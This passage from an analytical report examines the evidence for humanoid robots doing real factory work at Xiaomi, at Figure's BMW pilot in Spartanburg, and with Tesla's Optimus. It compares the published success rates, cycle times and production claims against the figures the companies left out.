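| Robots in March | 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes |
| Robots in July | 98% | 8 | 63 minutes |
| Human workers | 99% | 4 | 127 minutes |

A gap of one percentage point therefore means twice as many failures. The pace of the line doesn't affect this ratio, because a slower line reduces both failure counts by the same proportion. Rounding can change it, though. If the robots are exactly one point behind and the workers' true success rate is anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, the robots fail between 1.7 and 3 times as often.

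By the same arithmetic, Xiaomi eliminated almost four-fifths of the robots' failures in four months, and it would have to halve the rest to match the workers. That last step may still be difficult, since engineers usually fix the common causes of failure first and are left with rare ones.

One shift of data, let alone three hours, would be too little to show whether they had managed it. With a true success rate of 98%, the robots could easily have three to 13 failures in a shift by chance, while workers at 99% could have one to eight. To distinguish the two rates reliably, Xiaomi would need roughly 2,300 attempts each from robots and workers, or about six full shifts.

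Eight failures a shift might be acceptable if the robots detected and corrected them. If each failure stopped the line until a technician arrived, the plant would still need someone close to the station all day. That person could look after several stations at a 98% success rate, but would struggle to do so at 90.2%.

### The eight-hour shift in November

On 3 November 2026, Xiaomi announced its robots' first eight-hour shift at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where it also received two awards. The robots worked at the panel-sorting station in the final assembly shop, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026). Xiaomi said they met the station's needs all day and corrected errors autonomously. IT Home's *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026), which draws on Xiaomi's WeChat account, calls this an initial validation of their ability to work on a production line.

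QbitAI's article is enthusiastic about Xiaomi but has the most detail. Two full-size humanoids worked side by side. Driverless carts brought the bins and took loaded racks away. The robots' scheduling software exchanged data with the plant's production system, so nobody had to scan a code or press a button. If a panel got stuck, the robot pulled it out a little, lined it up again and pushed it back in. A smaller wheeled robot cleared up dropped parts. Safety staff stood by throughout but did not have to step in.

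The shift was a different kind of test from the one in March. Sorted panels wait in a rack, so the robots can fall behind for a few minutes and catch up later, whereas at the nut station they have to be ready for every casting. Charging is also easier during panel sorting, because one robot can keep working while the other walks to a charger, as happened when one battery ran low during the shift. Two robots that load opposite sides of a casting can't cover for each other without changing the process.

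*Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) cites a post on note, a Japanese blogging site, that reports charging stops at three hours and two minutes and at six hours and three minutes. The post is weak evidence, but if a charge does last about three hours, battery life may also have determined the length of the March trial.

Xiaomi did not publish the number of panels or the success rate for the shift, according to Maxam's summary of a report by the news site Electrek. If each car takes one panel on each side of its console, a shift at the line's fastest pace would need about 758 panels, one every 38 seconds. At July's success rate of 90%, about 76 installations would fail. To get through the day without human help, the robots must have become much more reliable since July, corrected most of their own failures, or left some panels in the wrong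 place for someone else to fix. The line may also have run more slowly that day.

By Xiaomi's own account, the single day's work was a supervised trial, with staff on standby. eWeek reported in August that Xiaomi's robotics division had no revenue from outside the company and was still focused on prototypes and internal tests.

### Doubts about the video

The footage of the shift runs at between 10 and 100 times normal speed, according to QbitAI. At 100 times, eight hours last less than five minutes, and a technician who spent a minute freeing a jammed panel would be on screen for 0.6 seconds. At 10 times, the technician would appear for six seconds, long enough for a viewer to notice if the camera's view included the technician.

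Speeding up a video also makes teleoperation harder to recognise. Remote operators tend to hesitate before a grasp and make small corrections as they approach, and these signs disappear at high speed. Even footage at normal speed could not rule out a remote operator. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how autonomous the robots in the video really are. None of this is evidence that a person controlled them. Companies speed up long recordings because few people would watch eight hours of footage.

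Xiaomi could easily answer most of the doubts by publishing a time for every bin and rack that passed through the station, with a list of any occasions when a person took control or touched a part. The company probably has those times, because the robots exchanged data with the plant's production system. These records would be far more informative than a longer video.

Xiaomi does not seem to have replied publicly to the doubts. Lei answered questions on the social network Weibo that week, but the answer QbitAI reproduced was about a different subject. He wrote that a humanoid can move to other jobs and settings without hardware changes.

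## Figure's robots at BMW in Spartanburg, 2024 to 2026

The Californian company Figure had humanoid robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for most of 2025. The companies say the robots completed about 30,000 work cycles, roughly 200 times as many as Xiaomi's robots probably completed in three hours. But Figure's final report on the pilot gives no success rate, so there is much better evidence of how long its robots worked than of how well they did the job.

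### The agreement and the 2024 test

Figure was two years old when it signed its first commercial agreement, with BMW, in January 2024. Figure (2024) planned to look for suitable tasks first and then bring robots into the plant in stages. According to Fortune, the companies did not disclose the price or length of the contract. Hu (2024), in *BMW taps humanoid startup Figure to take on Tesla's robot*, reported that they did not disclose the number of robots either. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, told Hu that the number would start small and grow if the robots met their performance targets. The robots were to work in areas including the body shop and the warehouse within 12 to 24 months.

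Figure kept to part of this schedule. A robot was loading sheet metal during production hours after about 14 months, but the first logistics work came after 29 months. It is harder to judge whether the robots met the targets for expansion, because the companies kept those targets private.

The first test in the plant lasted several weeks. It used Figure's second model, Figure 02, a two-legged robot that weighs 70 kg, stands about 170 cm tall and can carry 20 kg, according to BMW Group (2024). The robot put sheet-metal parts into fixtures, and the parts went into the chassis of cars. In a press release of 6 August, BMW Group (2024) called the test successful but added that there were no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any there.

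Five weeks later, a BMW web article described Figure 02 as "currently being tested" in Spartanburg. The robots may have returned by then, or the writer may have reused older text.

### Three parts on a welding fixture

Figure 02 had essentially one job at BMW, otherwise done by a worker. It took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Conventional six-axis robot arms then welded the parts together and fed them into the main line, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. As at Xiaomi's nut station, the humanoid loaded a machine and other equipment did the joining.

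The fixture is inside an enclosed cell with a door. BMW required a cycle time of 84 seconds, and the robot had 37 of those to load three parts once the door opened, or about 12 seconds per part. Figure allowed two seconds for the placement itself. The welding arms presumably needed most of the other 47 seconds.

Each part had to end up within 5 mm of its correct position. This tolerance is looser than the fraction of a millimetre on Neuromeka's motor line, but small errors in angle matter more with large parts. If the robot holds a half-metre panel one degree off, the far end is almost 9 mm out of place. BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) also mentions a locating pin less than a centimetre wide, which required accuracy of a few millimetres.

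Walking adds to the difficulty because a legged robot, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, stops in a slightly different place each time. Figure's engineers worked on fast, accurate foot placement, and they built calibration tools for use in the plant so that different robots would perform alike.

Figure estimates that its robots took over 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles (about 320 km). Over 30,000 cycles, that is roughly 40 steps and 11 metres per cycle, with an average step of 27 cm. The robot was walking short distances between a rack and a fixture rather than moving around the plant.

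### One robot or a fleet

In November 2024 Figure described its robots as "an autonomous fleet" that did the BMW job 400% faster than before, with a success rate seven times higher, according to a post that Robotic Gizmos reproduced. The post didn't include the earlier speed or success rate. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if the new rate was seven times the old one, the earlier robots succeeded in at most about 14% of attempts. Those may have been the robots in the test that BMW had called successful. But Figure may have meant something looser, such as seven times fewer failures.

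In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Jason Del Rey of Fortune asked BMW for details, its spokesman Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working in the plant at any given time, and that it was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. Wilson would not say whether BMW had just one robot or several that took turns.

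At a conference in early March, Adcock said that the robots were now running every day. Fortune could not establish whether they had started production work by then. BMW told the magazine that practice outside production hours continued until sometime in March, and that a single robot then did the same job in live production. On 31 March Adcock posted a video of this with the comment "This isn't a test", showing one robot loading parts while a second stands idle beside it.

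Neither Adcock nor Figure had answered Fortune's questions when it published its article on 6 April 2025. Adcock later accused Fortune of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and warned that Figure's lawyers would pursue all available remedies, including defamation claims, as quoted in *Figure AI and the $39 Billion Question*, an unsigned article on The Mimic, a small robotics site. According to that article, no lawsuit had become public by February 2026. In the quoted passage, Adcock doesn't give a number of robots or dispute a particular date.

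Some of the disagreement may be over what the words mean. Figure's November post referred to "the end-to-end use case", which suggests that "end-to-end" meant one whole task, from the rack to the fixture. Several robots taking turns at one station could also be called a small fleet. But readers of the February post were unlikely to guess that the robots were practising while the line was idle.

Figure's own account, written after the pilot ended, supports BMW on the timing and distinguishes testing from full deployment. The company wrote that it began testing at the plant within six months of first getting Figure 02 running, and started "full deployment" on an active line within ten months.

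The number of robots is uncertain. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports two, which would match the video. BMW's later press releases refer to "the robot Figure 02", as if there had been only one. Two robots taking turns would make practical sense for a ten-hour shift. The Mimic gives a battery life of five hours for the newer Figure 03, and if Figure 02's was no better, a single robot would have needed at least one long break to charge.

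Investors valuing Figure would also have had good reason to care about the dispute over whether a robot was practising after hours or supplying a production line. Fortune noted that Figure was reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion in February 2025, at a valuation of nearly $40 billion. The Mimic reports that Figure raised over $1 billion that September at a $39 billion valuation, and that BMW was its one confirmed commercial customer as of February 2026.

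### The results Figure published

Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours during the pilot and had helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. BMW published the same totals in February 2026.

The number of cars makes the robots' contribution sound larger than it was. For each of the 30,000 cars, a robot put the three parts of one assembly on a fixture. A writer for BimmerLife, the magazine of a BMW owners' club, who saw a video of the work at the plant, called it a "tremendously minor hand" in production. The number of cars also adds little to the number of parts, since 90,000 divided by three is exactly 30,000, and Figure may have calculated one from the other.

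Figure says the pilot lasted eleven months, while Torka, in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, says ten. Both report ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Eleven months of such shifts would be almost 2,400 hours, or somewhat fewer with holidays, and ten months would be almost 2,200. The reported 1,250 hours amount to 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure itself mentions "six months of daily runtime", so full shifts probably took up only about half of the pilot, with practice and shorter periods on the line making up the rest.

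Figure also named three measures that it used to judge the robots.

| Measure | What Figure counted | Requirement or target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | One complete cycle, including loading after the door opens | 84 seconds, with 37 for loading | Not published |
| Placement accuracy | Share of cycles in which all three parts were loaded correctly | Over 99% per shift | Not published |
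| Interventions | Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | Not published |

These measures are sensible, and the second is strict. As with Xiaomi's rule that both sides must be good, one badly placed part makes the whole cycle a failure. To succeed in 99% of cycles, a robot would have to place about 99.7% of parts correctly, assuming that the three placements are equally difficult and fail independently.

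But Figure gave only the targets. Assembly Magazine noted in its report on the pilot that the company had shared no data on how well the robots met them. Many later accounts reported the targets as results. *Figure 03 at BMW* (Nestler, 2026), for example, gives 99% as the success rate over the whole 1,250 hours and credits it to Figure 03, which had not yet worked at the plant. BMW says in its press release that the robots delivered "measurable added value" but includes no measurement of it, such as labour hours saved.

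The robots seem to have missed the third target at least some of the time, since Figure's conclusion mentions "every intervention logged" among the things that shaped its next robot. The company probably has a record of these interventions. A few in the early weeks would be unremarkable, but several per shift in the final month would mean that the robot still needed close supervision.

The second and third targets are also an odd combination. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle has 428 cycles, so a robot could fail in four of them and still be above 99%. To meet the target of zero interventions as well, the robot would have to notice and correct those failures itself, or somebody would have to correct them without stopping it. If a technician straightened a panel on the fixture while the robot waited for the door, that might not have counted as an intervention.

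### Why the average cycle took 150 seconds

Based on Figure's totals, the robots averaged an estimated 150 seconds per cycle, or 24 cycles an hour. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles, and the robots ran for 1,250 hours. At 84 seconds per cycle, or 43 cycles an hour, the same work would have taken 700 hours.

Figure published its totals as minimums, but rounding down can't explain a difference this large. Robots that kept to 84 seconds throughout would have loaded about 160,000 parts, far more than the "90,000+" Figure reported.

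The robots may still have met the 84-second requirement, because they may often have been ready before the station was. A robot can't load the fixture while the arms are welding, and it can't continue if the line stops or the racks are empty. The requirement may also apply to the line's fastest pace, as Xiaomi's 76 seconds does, in which case the station would normally have needed fewer parts. But to have met the requirement, the robots would have had to wait for 44% of their running time, compared with stoppages of perhaps 15% at Xiaomi's plant.

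Slow running at the beginning is another likely factor, since Wilson had said that the robot would start with short intervals in live production, but it is probably not the whole explanation. If the robots had worked at 84 seconds per cycle for half of the 1,250 hours, they would have completed nearly 27,000 cycles in that half, leaving only about 3,200 for the other. Those remaining cycles would have taken almost 12 minutes each on average, so the robots would have been standing still for most of the slow half.

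The result also depends on what Figure counted as runtime.

| What the 1,250 hours include | Estimated average cycle |
|---|---|
| Only time at the station during production | 150 seconds |
| One hour of breaks in every ten-hour shift | 135 seconds |
| The hours of two robots, with only one loading at a time | 75 seconds |

The last row assumes that Figure added up the hours of a working robot and a switched-on spare. The station would then have run for only 625 hours, and the average cycle would have been faster than required. But 625 hours is about three months of shifts, which doesn't match the six months of daily runtime that Figure reported. If Figure's total instead included some standby time, or some of the practice before live production, the actual average cycle would also be shorter than the total implies, but by less.

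The November 2024 figures are some evidence that the robots spent a lot of time waiting. Figure said then that its robots could make up to 1,000 placements a day, but in the later pilot they averaged 720 parts per ten-hour shift. If a placement means one part, they did less per day in production than a year earlier, although Figure had presumably improved them in between. A robot on a production line has to wait its turn before starting each cycle, which it doesn't have to do when practising. The comparison is rough because "up to 1,000" is a maximum and 720 is an average.

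The published totals also fit a less favourable reading, in which the robots needed about 150 seconds for a typical cycle and someone else loaded the fixture when the line was running fast. Figure could settle the question by publishing the share of cycles that the robots finished within 84 seconds, excluding the time when the fixture was not ready. It must have recorded cycle times, since they were one of its three measures.

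### Forearm failures and the end of the first pilot

Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part. It held the motors and electronics for three directions of wrist movement in a tight space, where heat builds up. A small circuit board there passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and some cables moved with the wrist. Cables that bend thousands of times a day tend to wear out, and a fault in a shared board can disable the whole wrist.

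In Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor now has a controller that communicates directly with the main computer, so there are fewer parts to fail and the heat is easier to remove.

Figure wrote that hardware failures were "minimal" but did not give a number, so it is difficult to estimate how much maintenance a plant would need to plan for. Ten forearm failures in 1,250 hours would mean one every 12 or 13 shifts, which a spare robot could cover. Fifty would mean one every two or three shifts. Xiaomi has published even less about broken hardware, and three hours would have been too short to reveal this kind of wear.

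According to Torka, BMW learned from the pilot that it had to involve the staff responsible for IT, workplace safety, production processes and logistics early on. BMW had chosen the body shop because it was already highly automated and its employees were used to new machines. Transport robots already delivered almost all the material there. A humanoid might have a harder time in final assembly, where more people work and fewer machines can exchange signals with it.

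BMW also reported that the move from the laboratory to the plant went faster than expected, and that movements trained in the laboratory soon worked in stable shifts. Still, about eight months passed between the announcement of the first test and the start of live production, including at least several weeks of practice in the plant.

Figure retired Figure 02 in November 2025 and brought the robots back from BMW. It was withdrawing the whole model after launching its successor, so there is no reason to think that BMW sent the robots away. Neither company mentioned a replacement at the welding fixture in its announcement. If workers went back to loading the fixture, the plant had been able to run the station without robots throughout.

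The pilot therefore reached the fourth of the five stages, regular shifts at a station, but not the fifth, a permanent station on which production depends. In February 2026 BMW said it had completed the pilot successfully and was considering further uses for Figure 03. By then it was also preparing a pilot in Leipzig with a wheeled robot from Hexagon.

### Figure 03 in parts logistics

Figure returned to Spartanburg with its new model in June 2026, this time in Hall 52, where BMW assembles versions of the X3. The robot does sequencing work, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and putting them into the slots of a trolley. The trolley goes to a collection point, and a small automated train or a transport robot then takes it to the line, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*.

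Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at the plant, said that this kind of job is common in car logistics and that the approach could spread if it works (Weber, 2026, *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant*). That is a reason for BMW to try it, since the cost of training a robot for one welding fixture is hard to recover elsewhere.

The new task is more varied than the old one. Carts, bins and parts are never in quite the same place, and some parts partly hide others. Figure 03 uses Helix 02, Figure's own VLA, to control its hands, arms, torso and feet together. The robot has to handle thin-walled parts gently and then pull a heavy metal cart on wheels, leaning back as it steps, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. It also has touch sensors in its improved hands and cameras in its palms, which should help when its own arm blocks the view from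 its head.

As in Xiaomi's panel sorting, time pressure is probably lower than at a station that loads a machine, but accuracy may matter more. The announcements do not include the number of parts a trolley holds, but if it had 20 slots, a robot that placed 99% of parts correctly would fill only about 82% of trolleys without a mistake. The measure Figure used in the body shop, with three parts per cycle, would therefore give a much worse result here even if the robot handled each part just as reliably.

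In its announcement, Figure calls the work "the first demonstration" of a logistics task at the plant. The company says it is showing how AI can "master" jobs that have held up factory logistics for generations, but the announcement includes no speed, success rate or number of hours to support this. BMW described the purpose more modestly, as validating Figure 03 in a real sequencing job, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. The project is also BMW's first use of a humanoid in logistics at any of its plants.

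BimmerLife counted five Figure 03 robots on their stands near the end of a plant tour in 2026. That is more than anyone counted in 2025, though the robots may not have had work to do. Production capacity is unlikely to limit the number, since Automotive Logistics reports that Figure's own factory can build 12,000 a year.

Journalists whom BMW invited to the plant in June watched one robot leave its charging station, walk to a stack of boxes, take out a part, put it in a trolley and pull the trolley across the floor. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a New York Times article from August, describes the robot's movements as slow and stiff. Wieland told the journalists, "They're still slower than humans", but added that the robots were "advancing fast".

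Wieland's remark is useful because BMW has little reason to understate the abilities of robots it is showing to the press. He was presenting Figure 03 in its new job, so his remark doesn't show whether Figure 02 kept up at the welding fixture. A robot that takes twice as long as a worker could still do the sequencing if BMW used two of them or ran one for two shifts, provided it rarely put a part in the wrong slot.

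Judging by the evidence from June, Figure 03 was at the demonstration stage or practising in the plant. The robot worked with real containers and a real trolley, but BMW did not say whether the parts it sorted went on to the line. By early December, neither BMW nor Figure appeared to have published a cycle time, an error rate or a count of finished trolleys.

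## Tesla's Optimus in Tesla's own factories

Tesla makes the two-legged humanoid Optimus and plans to use it first in its own factories, so there is no outside customer who could correct Tesla's account of the robot's work, as BMW's spokesman could with Figure's account of its robots at Spartanburg. The public record on Optimus consists mostly of statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and includes many production targets but almost nothing about how well a robot did a job.

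### Two robots in 2024 and thousands by 2025

In June 2024 Tesla announced on its official account that it had "2 Optimus bots performing tasks in the factory autonomously". At the shareholder meeting that month, Musk said he expected one or two thousand robots to be working in Tesla's factories by 2025. He raised the forecast in January 2025, when Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year and he was confident that several thousand of them would be doing useful things by year-end. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) compares these statements with what Musk told investors a year later.

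On the January 2026 results call, Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development. He said it had done "some basic tasks" but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", and that the robots were there mainly to learn. He did not answer when asked how many Tesla had. heise's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive* reports that Tesla built significantly fewer than 10,000 in 2025, and Electrek saw no evidence that it had built even hundreds.

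In financial reporting, "material" means large enough to matter to investors, so Musk's answer would be consistent with a handful of robots moving parts, but not with several thousand. Electrek took it to mean that no robots at all were doing useful work, which is not quite what he said.

Musk also said that Tesla stops using older versions of the robot as it develops new ones. This is a reasonable explanation for why few robots had accumulated in the factories, and Figure also retired Figure 02 when its successor was ready. But by then Figure could report 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts. Tesla does not seem to have published a similar total for any version of Optimus.

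| Date | Claim or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Two robots do factory tasks autonomously | "Some basic tasks", according to Musk in January 2026 |
| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots at work in Tesla's factories by 2025 | No use "in a material way" by January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, several thousand of them useful by year's end | Significantly fewer built, and Tesla gave no number |
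| January 2026 | Production to start before the end of 2026 | Production began in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Still open |

Tesla met the forecast about starting production, which it could do whether or not the robots were any use in a factory.

### Battery cells and water bottles

Optimus's best-known factory task is handling battery cells. At Tesla's 2024 shareholder meeting, Musk showed a video of an Optimus sorting cells into a box. In January 2026, heise suggested that Tesla seemed to have got no further.

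In this task, as at Xiaomi's nut station, the robot picks up a small metal object and puts it in a particular place. Tesla's task is probably easier in one respect, because the battery cells are cylinders and do not have to be turned to a particular angle, as Xiaomi's ridged nuts do. But a car battery can contain 800 cells. If a robot misplaced one cell in 1,000 and nobody noticed, more than half of all batteries would have at least one cell in the wrong place. A video of a few successful placements can't show whether a robot's error rate is anywhere near that low.

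It is also unclear how much of Optimus's work has involved teleoperation. In public demonstrations the robots did simple tasks like handing out water bottles, and Electrek reports that they relied heavily on remote operators. Tesla described the two robots of June 2024 as autonomous, and the demonstrations are not evidence about them. But Tesla has not said how it established that they were autonomous, or whether operators ever took over.

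Any count of robots in the factories may include some that handle real parts only so that operators can record training data.

### The Fremont line

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and converted their line to build Optimus. It moved workers and engineers from those two models, and dozens more from the Model Y, to Optimus, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

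The most specific production figures come from a September article by the technology news site The Information, *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which reported a roughly tenfold rise in output. According to Lambert's summary, Tesla increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000.

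Tesla itself has published much less. In its third-quarter report, released on 21 October, it calls the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" but gives neither annual capacity nor a production rate, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out. Tesla also gives no order numbers or sales revenue for Optimus in the report, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

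The same report describes the robots from the high-volume line as the first of production quality, and says Tesla has shown that its manufacturing process is suitable for a commercial product. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the passage. By contrast, The Information reported that the third-generation robots Tesla was building in September were not the version it planned to sell, which would have to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability. Both accounts could be right if "production quality" refers to how well Tesla builds the robots rather than how well they do production work.

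Musk told investors in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but that reaching this rate would take "a year, maybe longer", according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). That rate is about 20,000 robots a week. If August's output of "several hundred" a week means 300 to 500, production would have to grow 40 to 67 times.

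Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said production would move as fast as the slowest of them. If suppliers can deliver almost everything for 1,000 robots a week but only enough finger gears for 300, Tesla can finish only 300. This is one reason an assembly line's capacity is a poor guide to its first-year output.

Tesla has nevertheless begun building a second, larger robot factory in Austin, Texas. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk predicted that Optimus might eventually bring in around 80% of Tesla's revenue. Optimus currently brings in no revenue, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

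### Robots built and robots at work

Tesla was building several hundred humanoids a week in August, so it probably made far more in one week than Xiaomi and Figure used in their trials combined. Very few seem to be doing a factory worker's job. The Information found that Tesla used most of them for testing, training and data collection. Tesla kept its factory robots in tightly controlled, supervised areas and programmed them for specific tasks.

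| What is counted | Latest information |
|---|---|
| Robots built | Several hundred a week in August 2026, according to The Information |
| Robots doing specific tasks in Tesla's factories | Some, but no published number |
| Robots on regular production shifts | None confirmed |
| Robots delivered to other companies | None expected before about the end of 2027 |

Lambert considers it a serious limitation that the robots do only specific tasks, because they can't yet handle jobs Tesla hasn't prepared them for. This is a problem for selling a general-purpose robot, but it matters less at a single station. Figure 02 had essentially one job at BMW, and a plant manager would rather have a robot that does one job reliably than one that does 20 badly. Tesla could defend the narrow range of tasks more easily if it named them and published results. Without that information, it is hard to tell why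 a plant would choose Optimus over a conventional robot arm.

"Programmed" could mean stored movements or a neural network trained on one task, but neither fits well with Tesla's announcement in July. PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) reports that Tesla said Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn to work without being programmed. Tesla was describing the future, so the September report does not disprove the claim. But "first" is doubtful, because Xiaomi's humanoids were already using a learned model in March, and Xiaomi trained that model's successor mainly on recordings of people at work.

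Tesla does not appear to have published a success rate, cycle time or number of interventions for any factory task, including handling battery cells. It also does not appear to have published how many hours the robots worked, how many parts they handled or the line pace they would have to meet. Xiaomi and Figure each released at least some of these figures, though they used far fewer robots than Tesla has built.

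Tesla probably has records of how well its robots perform, since a company that runs robots to collect data presumably knows how often they drop things. It may be keeping the results private because it thinks they would look poor, or would be outdated within weeks as the robots keep changing. Both reasons are understandable, but they leave Tesla's claims about useful work unsupported.

On the available evidence, Optimus is at the second of the five stages, practice in the plant outside production. Some of the supervised robots may have reached the third stage, a trial on live production. To confirm that, Tesla would have to name a station where the robots work and say whether its parts go into cars or batteries for sale.

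### Hands, wear and unfinished software

On a call in October, Musk said Tesla still had to solve the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability before it could sell it. An Optimus engineer on the same call said the hand and the custom gears were among the hardest pieces of hardware, and that the gears' reliability still worried the team (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

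Musk explained that the hand is difficult because the fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but also survive constant rubbing and pressure. Human skin has to meet the same demands, and it can do so because it heals.

Version 2.5 of Optimus had trouble with its hands, and in January 2026 Tesla promised a new hand design for the third generation. The Information reported in September that the new robots' hands were also fragile, that parts were misaligned on the assembly line, and that suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. The redesign may have improved the hands, but it evidently didn't solve the problem.

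One of Musk's requirements was that the robot should not wear out after a month of use, though he didn't say that current robots last only that long. A robot that worked around the clock and grasped one part every 76 seconds, the fastest pace of Xiaomi's line, would close its hand about 34,000 times in a month. It would run for 720 hours, a little over half the total that Figure reported for its pilot at BMW, where the forearm was the part that failed most often. Tesla wants its first customers to use Optimus for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, so its robots would reach such totals quickly.

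Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the AI architecture, the basic design of the networks that control the robot. The company plans to put its new AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027. The chip has roughly ten times the computing power of the current one, so it could run a larger network or run the same network faster, but it will not by itself give the robot new skills.

Musk expects Tesla to solve all these problems around the end of 2027, when it also plans to make its first deliveries to other companies. That leaves little time for testing. Engineers can speed up some wear tests by running a hand continuously on a bench, but convincingly showing that a robot can last a year in a factory takes about a year. According to 易, Musk also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, which suggests the first deliveries will be small.

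### The Optimus Academy

Tesla is building robots in large numbers before they can do much because it wants them to produce their own training data. It improves its driving software in a similar way, using recordings from customers' cars, but there is no comparable fleet of humanoids. Musk said on the October call, "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*).

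Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and let them practise a wide range of tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Tesla was still setting up the academy in early December, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

Optimus would first learn from people. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said on the July results call that the robots watch factory employees, a dedicated team records high-quality demonstrations, and the company uses internet videos of people doing manual work. *Business Insider* reported in October, as Stanciuc notes, that trainers in Fremont wore helmets with cameras.

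The robots would then practise by themselves, in simulation and on real objects. Tesla calls this self-play. The software would learn from the practice through reinforcement learning, which Musk compared to how a toddler learns by playing.

The case for practice on this scale is fairly strong. Ten thousand robots working ten hours each would record 100,000 hours in a day, about as much as all the human recordings behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1. These hours would also include failed grasps, slipping parts and the forces on the robot's own fingers. A large fleet would also reveal rare faults sooner. If one robot in 1,000 develops a certain fault each month, Tesla would see it about ten times a month among 10,000 robots but might wait years to see it among ten.

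The comparison with cars is imperfect, though, because customers buy Tesla's cars and drive them for their own reasons, which gives Tesla data as a by-product. A robot in the academy produces only data, and Tesla has to pay for the robot, the space, the objects and the repair staff. Someone or something also has to reset each task, which is easy if the robot can take the battery cells back out of the box but much harder if it has just driven a screw crookedly into a casting.

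Cost is probably not the obstacle. 凤凰网 reports that the cost of making Optimus is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat driverless car, which sells for $29,990. At that price, 10,000 to 20,000 robots would cost $300 million to $600 million. Early robots surely cost more, but Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026.

Changes to the robot are a more serious difficulty. Musk says parts of the design are still changing, and the hand has the most problems. Recordings of where objects are and what a task involves should remain useful after a redesign, but data on how hard to squeeze with a particular finger may not, because a finger with softer skin or different gears will behave differently. Tesla therefore has a reason to settle the hand design before it builds most of the academy's robots, but also a reason to build them soon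 so that the software is ready by late 2027.

The time needed depends on how quickly output grows.

| Robots built per week | Time to build 10,000 | Time to build 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (low estimate for August) | 33 weeks | 67 weeks |
| 500 (high estimate for August) | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 1,000 (target for the end of 2026) | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 20,000 (planned full rate) | Half a week | 1 week |

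If Tesla reached 1,000 a week at the start of 2027 and sent every robot to the academy, it would have 20,000 by mid-May. That would leave about seven months for practice before the first planned deliveries. If output had stayed at 300 a week from the beginning of September 2026, the 20,000th robot would not come off the line until December 2027.

Both the academy and sales depend on the robots being durable, and these times assume that they are. If each robot wore out after a month of practice, a production rate of 300 to 500 a week could sustain only about 1,300 to 2,200 working robots. Keeping 10,000 going would take about 2,300 new robots a week, more than twice the target for the end of 2026. Replacing only the hands would be cheaper, but the hands are the part Tesla has had the most trouble making.

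Electrek objected in January that Tesla was building the hardware before the software was ready, as it had done with driverless cars. The academy is Tesla's answer, since Tesla believes the software can't become ready without the hardware. Xiaomi's mix of many human recordings and far fewer robot ones suggests a middle course. Nobody has yet shown which approach produces the more reliable factory robot, and Tesla's will be hard to judge until the company publishes results for a task.

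### The video Musk promised

On 21 October Musk said Tesla would release a new Optimus video in a month or two, showing the robot doing things nobody had programmed in advance. He argued that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would not work in the real world. 胡 notes that Tesla has rarely shown Optimus handling objects since it unveiled the prototype.

A video would be useful evidence that Optimus can generalise if it showed an outsider choosing the task, ran at normal speed without cuts, and included any failed attempts. Tesla would also have to state that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. Such a demonstration would still not give the success rate over a shift.

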